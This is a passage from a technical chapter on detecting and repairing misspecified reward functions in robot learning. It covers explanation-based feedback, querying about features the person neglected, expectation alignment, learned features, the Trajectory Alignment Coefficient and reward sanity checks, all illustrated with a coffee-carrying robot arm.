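$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

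Here c is the stated probability of being right, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A wrong prediction made with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while one made with 60% confidence adds 0.36. People get the best expected score by stating their real confidence. The driving study's method instead adds the confidence rating for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one, so someone who is 60% sure would do best by claiming to be certain.

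## Using explanations to find and repair errors in the robot's objective

Someone who passes such a test knows what the robot is optimising, and may now see that the objective is wrong. To repair it, the robot reveals what it has learned, the person points out an error, the robot changes its reward, and the person checks the new version, repeating these steps as needed. How long this takes depends on how much information each correction gives. If the coffee robot reports a laptop penalty of 1 and the person says only "that's wrong", the correct penalty could still be any other number. "Too low" narrows the range, and "it should be 4" gives the exact value, but the person may not be able to come up with that number.

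### Rejecting an explanation

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learns from recorded drives. Whenever dogs cross the road in the recordings, a person is walking them, and the car stops. Several rewards fit this equally well, so the car might have learned to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including leaves and plastic bags. It is meant to stop for people or dogs, but if it has learned to stop only for people with dogs, it may drive on when a dog is alone.

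All four rewards lead to the same stop on these roads and differ only in the reason for it, so neither more recordings from those roads nor watching the car there will fix the problem. The researchers therefore have the car explain its reward in a familiar scene by giving an attribution, a number for how much each feature contributes. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), by the same three researchers, gives sample numbers for the car that stops for people with dogs: 0.25 for the person, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for the presence of an object. If the contributions add up, taking away the person removes 0.75 of the total of 1, which leaves little reason to stop. A tester can discover this without having thought of a dog alone, but must notice that 0.15 is too low.

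The algorithm starts from pairs of trajectories in which someone has marked the better one. It uses the noisily rational model to work out how probable each candidate reward is, and then repeats these steps:

1. Take the most probable reward and explain it at each of a set of test states, which come from the training data.
2. Ask the tester to approve or reject each explanation.
3. After a rejection, ask for the correct attribution. If the tester can't give it, draw another reward from the current probabilities, explain that one too, and ask which explanation is closer to being right.
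4. Update the probabilities with all the answers so far, and stop once the tester approves every explanation.

The update is

$$P(R \mid D, C) \propto P(C \mid R)\,P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

where D is the set of ranked trajectories and C the tester's feedback. The new term, P(C | R), is zero for any reward that conflicts with the feedback and equal for all the others. If the tester prefers explanation a to explanation b, a reward survives only if its own explanation is closer to a than to b.

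Suppose the coffee robot is choosing among laptop penalties of 1, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and the person wants 4. The robot explains a penalty of 1, which the person rejects, and then a penalty of 6, which the person finds closer to what they want. Everything below 3.5 is nearer to 1 than to 6, so 1 and 3 drop out. Comparing 4 with 12 then removes 12, and comparing 4 with 6 leaves only 4.

For rewards that are weighted sums, Mahmud and colleagues prove that a comparison between two random explanations halves the space of possible weights on average. Removing 90% of the space therefore takes about four comparisons, and removing 99% takes about seven. A single correct attribution would narrow the space even further. Mahmud and colleagues compute attributions as the gradient of the reward, meaning how much the reward changes when a feature changes slightly, and for a weighted sum the gradient is the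 list of weights. But comparisons are more realistic feedback, because supplying that list amounts to writing the reward function by hand, which more than half of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study got wrong.

The researchers tested the method on five small simulated tasks in which the training data was ambiguous about something that mattered later. The table shows the average reward in new situations for the same learner without explanations, for two kinds of explanation with comparisons as feedback, and for a robot that has the true reward.

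| Task | What the training data left open | No explanations | Gradient | Saliency | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Whether water is bad or just the places where it usually was | −6.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Dogs | Whether to stop for a dog alone | −4.2 | −2.0 | −15.6 | −2.0 |
| Lava | Whether lava is bad, since it never appeared | −7.7 | −2.5 | −5.5 | −2.5 |
| Routes | How to separate phone reception from accidents, which occurred together | −6.2 | −4.4 | −4.5 | −3.6 |
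| Coins | Whether an object's type or its colour matters | 0.0 | 29.1 | 28.6 | 29.3 |

Gradient explanations brought the learner close to the best possible result in four of the tasks, and about two thirds of the way there in the routes task. Without explanations, accuracy stopped improving at 128 ranked pairs for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks, in tests of up to 2,048 pairs, so more data would not have had the same effect.

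The saliency column shows how much the form of the explanation matters. Saliency explanations give the size of each feature's contribution but not its sign. In the dog task, the tester could tell that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them, and the result was far worse than with no explanations. In the water task, the tester only needed to know which feature mattered, so the missing sign did no harm.

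All of these results come from a simulated tester who never makes a mistake and measures the similarity of two explanations exactly as the algorithm does. Real people would have to make a lot of comparisons, because the experiments used 64 for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks. At ten seconds each, 256 comparisons take about 43 minutes. The algorithm also treats an approved explanation as exactly right. If the coffee robot explains a penalty of 3, and a person who wants 4 decides that this is close enough, the probability of 4 falls to zero. An earlier version, *REVEALE* by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), lets the tester decline to compare two explanations. For neural networks, the method uses a softer rule, which adds a penalty during training when the network's explanations look more like the rejected ones. A similar rule would probably suit human testers with weighted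 sums too.

### Naming the feature that the demonstrations left open

A tester who looks only at explanations has to find the suspicious number alone. Ambiguity-sensitive querying, the method that Merker and colleagues developed, gives the robot a way to find it first. It starts from the coffee demonstrator who was too busy with the cup to keep a steady distance from the laptop. In the usual noisily rational model, one number β covers how carefully the person does everything. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

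$$P(\tau \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Each feature's weight appears only multiplied by β, the care the person took over that feature. Someone who isn't paying attention to a laptop therefore demonstrates the same routes whether or not the laptop matters to them. If β is zero for the laptop, no number of demonstrations will reveal its weight in the objective.

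What the robot can see is which features vary. Someone who is careful about a feature keeps it within a narrow range, while a neglected feature wanders. To know how much variation is normal, the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features, and record the variance of each feature when the demonstrator attends to it and when they don't. For each set U of features that the person may have neglected, the robot then computes

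$$P(U \mid v) \propto P(U)\prod_i P(v_i \mid o_i)$$

Here v lists the observed variances, and o is 0 for the features in U and 1 for the rest. A language model provides the prior P(U) by judging which features matter for the task, and this prior keeps the robot from asking about the fork.

For example, suppose three demonstrations pass the laptop at 10, 30 and 50 cm, a variance of 400, and tilt the cup by 2, 3 and 4 degrees, a variance of 1. In the simulations, the laptop variance averaged 100 for attentive demonstrators and 400 for inattentive ones, while the tilt variance averaged 4 for attentive demonstrators and 100 for inattentive ones. Merker and colleagues found that these variances roughly follow a chi-squared distribution. With three demonstrations, the probability density of a variance v is then exp(−v/m)/m, where m is the average variance. The observed laptop variance is therefore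 about 5 times as likely if the person neglected the laptop, and the observed tilt variance is about 20 times as likely if they attended to the cup. If all four possibilities are equally likely beforehand, the robot calculates a 79% probability that the person neglected only the laptop, 16% that they neglected neither, 4% that they neglected both and 1% that they neglected only the cup.

High variance can also mean that the person doesn't care about a feature. The robot therefore tells them which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from the combined set, it gives the laptop a low β in the old demonstrations and a high one in the new, and does the reverse for the other features. This protects it from the demonstrator's earlier inattention. A robot that assumed β = 1 throughout assigned 87% probability to a laptop penalty of 1 after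 seeing one mistaken direct route in situation 1. With a β of zero for the laptop, the same mistake leaves its probabilities for the penalty unchanged.

When the simulated person had neglected the cup, the laptop or a bystander, the method needed fewer extra demonstrations to recover the true reward than asking about random features did. The robot did well on height above the table from the start, however, because routes that were good on the other three features also happened to stay low. So a feature can be underspecified without causing bad behaviour, and asking about it may waste the person's time.

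### Whether people's demonstrations improved

In the user study described earlier with a real Franka arm, the 12 participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features (the laptop and a bystander) under each of the three conditions (a named feature, the robot's current route, or no guidance). The researchers added these demonstrations to a fixed initial set, learned a reward from the combined set, and used the true reward to score the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. They reported the change in true reward as a fraction of the range of true rewards in the test set.

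The reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its route. Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001 for both), although the improvement was small, at 2% of the range.

Much of the difference comes from how the robot used the demonstrations. The researchers applied the special weighting only to demonstrations from the group that heard the feature's name, because the robot could assume people were paying attention to the feature only if it had asked them to. When they dropped the weighting, the result with the explanation fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied it to every condition, the explanation still gave the best result, but no difference between conditions was significant. The study therefore supports asking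 and reweighting together, but gives much weaker evidence that the demonstrations themselves became more useful.

After hearing about the laptop, people changed their demonstrations, though not always in the intended way. They let the other features vary more, which fits the weighting's assumption, but they also differed more from each other in how far they stayed from the laptop. Some took the sentence as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others stayed as far away as they could. The average distance barely changed. The sentence doesn't reveal what the robot currently believes about the laptop, and Merker and colleagues suggest pairing the feature's name with a picture of the intended behaviour. Reporting the robot's current estimate might also reduce misunderstanding, for example, "I lose 1 point for each cell beside the laptop, and I'm not sure that's enough."

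The study also made the person's job easier than it would be at home. The experimenters told participants all four objectives and repeated them before each condition, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted and couldn't be truly indifferent to the laptop. The robot never named the wrong feature in the study. If it did, it would ask for demonstrations it didn't need and discount good evidence it already had. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot could ask whether the feature matters at all before anyone has to move the arm.

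### Choosing between two trajectories

Someone who had trouble demonstrating the right distance the first time may have trouble again. The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaces the new demonstrations with preference queries, so the robot produces the trajectories and the person only has to pick one.

The robot first edits its beliefs about the weights, according to what the variance test and the language model found. It keeps its estimate for the cup, which the person demonstrated carefully. It discards its estimate for the laptop and starts again with all values equally plausible. For the fork, it assumes a weight near zero. The researchers call the result an informed prior. The robot then picks the query whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most:

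$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(w \mid q)\big]$$

H is entropy (uncertainty measured in bits), Q is the pair of trajectories, and q is the person's answer. If the coffee robot considers laptop penalties of 1, 3 and 4 equally likely, asking the person to choose between the two routes in situation 1 gives it 0.53 bits of information on average. Asking in situation 2 gives it almost none, because all three penalties favour the direct route there. With the informed prior, most of the robot's remaining uncertainty is about the laptop penalty, so it asks mostly about the laptop without being told to.

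In simulation, the informed prior led to 13% higher reward than the standard method after five queries and 11% higher after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries.

The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on, but this had a drawback in simulation, which the coffee example illustrates. A person who weighs everything and picks the detour in situation 1 reveals that avoiding two laptop cells is worth four extra steps, which, as before, leaves only a 6% probability that the penalty is 1. A person who looks only at the laptop would pick the detour whatever the penalty, because it has fewer laptop cells. If the robot takes this into account, its probabilities barely change, to 31% for a penalty of 1 and 35% for each of the others, because it has learned that laptops are bad but not how bad they are compared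 with extra steps. In the simulations with one neglected feature, rewards learned with the informed prior and this kind of guidance rose quickly and then declined with further queries.

The user study had four conditions, which used neither idea, each idea alone, or both together. In every condition, each of the 12 participants did two tasks and answered ten queries about each. In the table, the effect size is the average improvement over the condition with neither idea, divided by how much that improvement varied between people. Workload is scored from 0 to 100, and a rank of 1 is the most preferred.

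| Condition | Effect on reward | p | Workload | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | | | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 1.36 | 0.003 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Named feature | 1.55 | 0.001 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 5.84 | < 0.001 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Each idea helped by about the same amount, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Naming the feature also lowered the workload, though it had not when people had to push the arm. Participants found the queries easier to answer and understood their purpose better, but their rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly. One participant "liked balancing the [features]" without being told where to look.

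These results are stronger than those of the demonstration study. They also partly contradict the simulations, in which naming the feature without the informed prior eventually did worse than naming nothing, possibly because the simulated person could weigh four features at once without getting confused. For real people, the benefit of focusing on one feature may outweigh the lost information about trade-offs, at least for the first ten queries. It would make sense for the robot to broaden its questions later, but the researchers leave this to future work.

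The study still gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, and the flawed demonstrations came from a simulator, so it did not test the whole process from a person's own demonstrations to the repaired reward. Compared with guiding the arm in the earlier study, answering queries was much less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7), but overall workload was not significantly lower.

### Working back from what the person expected

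In the examples so far, the person knew what they wanted and the robot misread the evidence. A person can also state an objective clearly and get the wrong result because they are mistaken about the robot. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a household robot for tea. A robot that takes the request literally would use the nearest leaves, which are the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. But the user has also described a plan: put the ladder by the cupboard, climb up, fetch the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't follow this plan because it can't climb ladders, but the plan still shows that the user wanted the good leaves.

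The robot can simulate the plan in the world as the user imagines it. At the end, there is tea, it contains good leaves, the ladder is by the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. The user must want some combination of these facts that includes the tea. The user didn't mention the other three, so there are eight possible combinations. If the robot can reach the good leaves with its arm and also push the ladder into place, it can satisfy everything except the use of the ladder, so it needs to ask only about that. Asking "is tea all you want?" would be less useful, because people don't mention things they can't imagine being otherwise, such as that tea should contain water.

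Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, apply the same idea to reward functions. They describe what a person expects by how often the robot should visit certain states:

$$\sum_{s \in S_e} x^{\pi}(s) \;=\; 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{s \in S_e} x^{\pi}(s) \;>\; 0$$

Here x is how often policy π visits state s, with later visits counting for less, and S_e is the set of states that the expectation concerns. The left-hand condition means "never go there" and the right-hand one means "go there at some point". The general definition also allows other limits. A person considers a reward function good enough if, in the world as they picture it, every policy they think the robot might choose meets their expectations. The reward is misspecified if some optimal policy in the robot's actual world fails to meet one of those expectations.

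Suppose the person gives the coffee robot its usual penalties in situation 1. They expect it to take the detour along the edge of the table, which scores −10, because the route past the laptop scores −14. They don't know that the arm can also swing out over their lap. That route takes 7 steps and crosses no laptop cells, so it scores −7. A robot that maximises the stated reward will therefore carry hot coffee over the person's legs.

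Under expectation alignment, the robot first plans using the person's model of the world, where the lap route doesn't exist. Every optimal plan in that model goes along the edge and reaches the destination, so the person might require the robot to visit both. No optimal plan goes past the laptop or over the lap, so the person might forbid either. The robot then looks for a plan that works in the real world and satisfies all of these possible expectations. The edge route does, so the robot takes it without asking anything.

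Now suppose a lamp blocks the edge of the table. No remaining plan satisfies every possible expectation, so the robot finds one that breaks as few as it can and asks about those. It asks whether it needs to go along the edge, and the person says no. It then asks whether it needs to avoid the space over the person's lap, and the person says yes. The only route left is past the laptop, so the robot asks whether it needs to avoid that too. If the person says no, it takes that route, and if they say yes, it reports that it can't do the job as expected.

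The last question also shows that the algorithm handles dangers and destinations better than trade-offs. The person's penalty of 4 meant that the robot should avoid laptop cells unless the alternative is worse, but a yes-or-no question reduces this to either a ban or indifference.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also argue that there may be no single true reward for the robot to recover. In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, and the person confuses the two. This person would reject any reward that makes the robot press the right switch and accept only rewards that lead to the unsafe state. The argument depends on the reward scoring switch presses. If the person could reward the safe state itself, the same reward would work both in the real world and in the world as the person believes it to be. This is a good reason to state objectives as outcomes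 where possible, but practitioners often reward intermediate steps to guide the robot.

In five kinds of grid world, the algorithm asked a simulated user between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the layout, and the user answered every question correctly. The algorithm took less than four minutes even on the largest grids. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asked no questions, violated about one to six expectations per problem. Because only the first method could ask questions, the comparison mostly shows the value of asking.

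The algorithm also needs the person's beliefs about the robot as input, and the experiments provided them. In the coffee example, this input is the person's belief that the arm can't reach over their lap. If the robot wrongly assumes they know the arm can, it will infer that they expect the coffee to travel over their lap.

### When the robot has no feature for what matters

Every repair described so far rearranges things that the robot can already measure, which sometimes isn't enough. In one demonstration for *Asking Smarter Questions*, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen and had to stay away from the stove. The feature for this measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still get a good score. Changing the feature's weight would make the arm keep further from the centre, but the feature would still not measure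 the distance to the edge.

The problem is worse when the feature is missing altogether. Suppose there is a vase on the coffee table, and the robot has no feature for vases. The direct route takes 6 steps and passes the vase, while the detour takes 8 steps and passes one laptop cell. The person takes the detour to protect the vase, but in the robot's model the detour only adds two steps and a laptop cell. If the robot initially considers laptop penalties of 1, 3 and 4 equally likely and assumes β = 1, it now assigns 84% probability to a penalty of 1, which makes it less careful around laptops.

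The variance test can't detect a missing feature, because the robot can't compute the variance of something it doesn't measure. A tester who compares explanations would see that the vase appears in none of them and could keep rejecting them, but Mahmud and colleagues' algorithm would keep searching for better weights for the features it has.

None of the robot's candidate rewards explains the behaviour well, which is the warning sign. With β = 1, even the best-fitting penalty gives the detour a probability of only 5%. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this sign by having the robot estimate β together with the weights. If the person looks unreliable under every reward the robot can represent, the robot learns less from what they did. Suppose the coffee robot considers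 values of 0, 0.25 and 1 for β equally likely. After the detour, it assigns a probability of 66% to β = 0, 32% to β = 0.25 and 2% to β = 1. It also assigns only 38% to a laptop penalty of 1, instead of 84%, which removes most of the error.

A low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because a clumsy or distracted person produces one too. Watching repeated choices helps to distinguish the two causes. Someone choosing at random between two routes would take the detour five times in a row only 3% of the time. If the person keeps taking it, they probably have a reason that the robot can't represent, and it is worth asking them what it is.

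The person could name the vase, and language models can now propose features from a description of the task. But a name doesn't tell the robot how to measure what the person has in mind, such as how close is too close. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, have people teach the measurement directly. The person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong, such as right beside the vase, to one where it is weak. The robot doesn't get a number for any position, only the information that the feature decreases along the way. It trains a neural network φ so that earlier positions s get higher values than later positions s′:

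$$P(s \text{ is stronger than } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

A movement through 20 positions provides 190 such ordered pairs, so a few movements can teach a simple feature. This is much less work than teaching a whole reward from camera images or joint positions, because the person shows one feature at a time.

The network then becomes one more feature in the weighted sum, and the robot learns its weight from demonstrations in the usual way. The detour no longer looks irrational. If the direct route passes two vase cells and the laptop penalty is 4, the detour is better for any vase penalty above 3. The robot learns what closeness to the vase means from the teaching movements, but they give no information about the weight, so it has to infer from the detour how much the person minds that closeness.

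A feature learned this way can still be wrong. If the vase stands in the same place during every movement, the network may learn to measure the distance to that corner of the table instead of the distance to the vase, which is the mistake the learner made in the water task. The person should reposition the vase between movements and then check the feature with the vase somewhere new.

The opposite error is that the robot's behaviour depends on something the person considers irrelevant. For example, the coffee robot might fumble a red cup because it learned with white ones. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) helps people diagnose such failures with counterfactual demonstrations, which show the robot succeeding after a change to the scene. If only the cup's colour changes, from red to white, the person can see that colour caused the failure and tell the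 robot that colour doesn't matter. The robot then trains on copies of its original examples with cups of other colours, so the person doesn't have to demonstrate the task again with each colour. In experiments, people understood failures better with these demonstrations, and the robot needed fewer new examples to adapt.

The person has to judge whether a change matters, because the same change can be irrelevant to one user and important to another. If the red cup belongs to a colleague who wants nobody else to use it, the robot should treat it differently. In that case, the person has found a feature that the reward needs, and training the robot to ignore colour would remove it.

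## Checking a reward function against a person's rankings and demonstrations

After a repair, someone has to check whether the new reward function is right. Few people can write down the correct weights to compare it with, but most can watch two trajectories and say which is better. A reward function also ranks trajectories, by their total reward, so the person can rank some trajectories and a tester can count how often the two rankings match.

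### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues turn this count into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is a rank correlation, a number that compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 when the orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For every pair that the person has compared, the tester works out which item the reward function would put first, and then calculates

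$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The person can leave some pairs out, but their preferences must not form a cycle.

Suppose the table in situation 1 has two more routes: one that passes a single laptop cell, and another that is a wide detour of 16 steps. The person ranks the four routes in the order shown, and a laptop penalty of 4 gives the same order. The last three columns are for candidate rewards.

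| Route | Steps | Laptop cells | Penalty 4 (the person) | Penalty 3 | Penalty 5 | Penalty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| One-cell route | 8 | 1 | −12 | −11 | −13 | −14 |
| Direct | 6 | 2 | −14 | −12 | −16 | −18 |
| Wide detour | 16 | 0 | −16 | −16 | −16 | −16 |
| Coefficient | | | | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Four routes make six pairs. A penalty of 6 orders five of them as the person does but ranks the wide detour above the direct route, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 4/6, or about 0.67. With a penalty of 5, those two routes tie, and the coefficient is 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91. All three candidates rank the person's best route first, so comparing only the best routes would not distinguish them. A reward that is zero everywhere ties every pair, and the formula becomes 0/0.

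The items can also be probability distributions over trajectories, which the reward function ranks by expected total reward. This lets the person compare risks. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 9 − 5 = 4 points on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is again 0.67.

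The car's disagreement is more serious than the coffee robot's. The coffee robot with a penalty of 6 only swaps the two worst routes, whereas the car would accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The coefficient counts each as one wrong pair, so a tester should look at which pairs disagree as well as at the score.

### Why shaping does not change the score

Potential-based shaping gives each state a score Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Along a trajectory, each state's score is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Over an infinite trajectory, everything cancels except the score of the starting state:

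$$\mathbb{E}[G'] = \mathbb{E}[G] - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

G is the total before shaping and G′ is the total after it. If all the trajectories start in the same place, or have the same distribution of starting states, shaping changes their totals by the same amount, so their order and the coefficient stay the same.

For finite routes, the score of the last state can also remain. With the earlier bonus of 1 point per cell of progress, every route that reached the destination gained 6 points, but a route that stopped halfway would gain only 3. Finite routes should therefore also end in the same place.

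Comparing routes from different tables can also be unreliable. The detour in situation 1 scores −10, and the direct route in situation 2 scores −12. Suppose routes in the first table start 6 cells from the destination and those in the second start 8 cells away. A bonus of 2 points per cell of progress then raises the totals to 2 and 4, which reverses their order. Muslimani and colleagues prove that some shaping function can cause such a reversal whenever the starting distributions differ. A tester can still pool pairs from several tables into one score, as long as both routes in each pair come from the same table.

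### What a high score can miss

A perfect score shows only that the reward agrees with the person on the pairs they compared. A laptop penalty of 3 scores 1 on the four routes above. On the longer table in situation 3, however, it sends the robot past the laptop when the person wants the detour. Adding that pair of routes lowers the coefficient to (6 − 1)/7, or 0.71. If none of the ranked routes passed the laptop, every laptop penalty would score 1, and so would a bonus for going near it.

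The trajectory with the highest total may also be one that nobody ranked, and the coefficient does not show this. If the arm can swing over the person's lap in 7 steps, a reward without a feature for laps gives that route −7, which is higher than the totals for all four trajectories in the table.

Muslimani and colleagues suggest getting a varied sample of trajectories from agents that have only partly learned the task under different rewards. They tested how sample size affects the scores in the hungry-and-thirsty grid world, where many of Booth and colleagues' experts had failed. For 54 reward functions, they compared scores from small samples with scores from 1,200 trajectories. The average correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. Twelve may not be enough for a robot arm, which can misbehave in many more ways than an agent on a four-by-four grid.

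People may also judge short clips by something other than their total reward. In one clip the coffee arm takes three steps towards the destination, and in another it takes three steps away. Both clips score −3, but most people would prefer the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret, meaning how far a clip departs from the best possible decisions, predicts people's preferences better than summed reward does. Using complete routes reduces this problem, because the extra steps from going the wrong way lower the total reward.

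### Whether the score helps people choose a reward

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the same grid world. Participants first saw 12 trajectories ranked by an expert's supposed preferences. They then made four choices in each of three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen reward function did better than agents trained on the other.

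| Condition | Successful choices | Workload (1–7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 s |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 s |
| With the coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 s |

Muslimani and colleagues report a 41% improvement in success. This improvement and the one in workload were significant. The differences in time were not, and the times exclude the work of making the ranking. Most participants liked the version with the plot best, and one said it showed "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not".

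The choices were quite favourable to the coefficient. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained with one reward were fed for an average of fewer than 2 of the 200 time steps, while agents trained with the other were fed for about 30 to 52. The expert's ranking also came from the same measure that decided which reward was better, so it contained no human mistakes.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder study, in which 11 practitioners set eight weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. They could all see the total their current weights gave each clip, but only six saw the coefficient.

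Workload was about 30% lower in the group with the coefficient. Agents trained on that group's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group (p = 0.042, one-sided). The 20% came from one participant, whose reward led to a landing 99% of the time. Agents trained on the other four rewards in that group never landed on the pad. With groups this small, a few people could have changed the result considerably.

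In the individual results, a low score was a good reason to reject a reward, but a moderately high score was not enough to accept one. The three rewards that scored below 0.5 never led to a landing on the pad, and the two that scored above 0.75 nearly always did. Between these, a reward that scored 0.68 never succeeded, while one that scored 0.62 always did.

The process still took a lot of work. Participants changed their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it, although the person whose reward function scored 0.62 made only five changes.

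In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many reward functions for a racing game and used a version of the coefficient to decide which were worth training on. This filter saves a lot of computing, because fully training an agent for the game takes about ten days. The preferences came from a vision-language model that compared agents from earlier rounds, so there were none to use in the first round. The filter also compared average reward per step, which can reverse the order of routes with different lengths, as it does in situation 2.

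### Comparing two reward functions

Sometimes a trusted reward already exists, such as a hand-written one that a learned reward is supposed to reproduce. For this case, Gleave and colleagues (2021) and Wulfe and colleagues (2022) developed distances that measure how different two reward functions are without training a policy on either. Shaping does not affect these distances, but Muslimani and colleagues point out that they require the true reward, which a tester usually lacks. The coefficient can also compare two rewards if the tester ranks trajectories by the trusted one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it this way on 500 trajectories with the same starting state, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used it on trajectories that agents produced during training.

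### Training a reward to agree with the rankings

Since adjusting weights by hand takes so long, a learning algorithm could do it instead, but it would have difficulty maximising the coefficient directly because the coefficient changes only when two routes swap places or become tied. Lowering the coffee robot's laptop penalty from 6 to 5.5 moves the penalty in the right direction but leaves the coefficient at 0.67, so the algorithm can't detect the improvement.

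Soft-TAC, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced with the Lunar Lander study, replaces the count with a smooth function:

$$\tilde{\sigma} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\big], \qquad L = 1 - \tilde{\sigma}$$

Here y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 if they prefer the second, and L is the loss that training minimises. Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows, the soft score approaches the coefficient if there are no ties. With α = 1, lowering the penalty from 6 to 5.5 raises the soft score from 0.67 to 0.70.

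The usual alternative to Soft-TAC is the cross-entropy loss, which comes from the noisily rational model. If a reward function scores the rejected trajectory 4 points above the preferred one, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that difference has a magnitude of 0.98, while Soft-TAC's is about 0.001. Soft-TAC's small gradient is useful when the person mislabelled the pair, because the error then has almost no influence. But Soft-TAC also gives little correction to a reward function that starts out badly wrong about a correctly labelled pair.

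Muslimani and colleagues prove that label noise does not change which reward scores best under Soft-TAC, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward fits all the correct labels. But the proof applies as α goes to infinity, and the experiments used α = 1.

In Lunar Lander, agents trained with Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference was not significant. Two other simulated control tasks showed no significant difference either. The clearest gain was in Gran Turismo, where the researchers used preferences for faster laps to learn a single weight, for progress along the track. Soft-TAC set the weight to 7.0, and the resulting agent had an average lap time of 270.7 seconds and failed to complete a lap with about 1 of the 552 cars. Cross-entropy set it to 0.5, and that agent averaged 277.7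 seconds and failed with about 11 cars.

### Sanity checks for hand-written rewards

Some errors are easy to find without collecting rankings. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues list eight sanity checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a problem, while one that fails any of the last four may have one. The coffee examples are not from the paper.

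| What to look for | How the coffee robot's reward might fail |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | It gives points for staying near the table's edge, which is only a way of avoiding the laptop |
| Wrong preferences | It prefers spilling the coffee halfway to not setting off |
| Wrong attitude to risk | It accepts a one-in-five chance of a spill to save a few steps |
| Loopholes | The arm can circle forever and collect points for progress |
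| Missing attributes | It has no feature for the vase |
| Redundant attributes | It penalises both a wet laptop and the cost of repairing it |
| Trial-and-error design | Engineers adjusted the weights until the arm behaved well on one table |
| Incomplete description | Nobody has written down the discount factor or when a task ends |

The researchers applied the checks to 19 papers on self-driving cars. They were confident that 13 of the reward functions included shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. For nine papers, they could calculate the rewards for crashing halfway through a trip and for staying parked, and in seven of those the reward for crashing was higher.

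The third check asks how much risk a reward accepts. It looks for the probability of success p at which the reward is indifferent between setting off and staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

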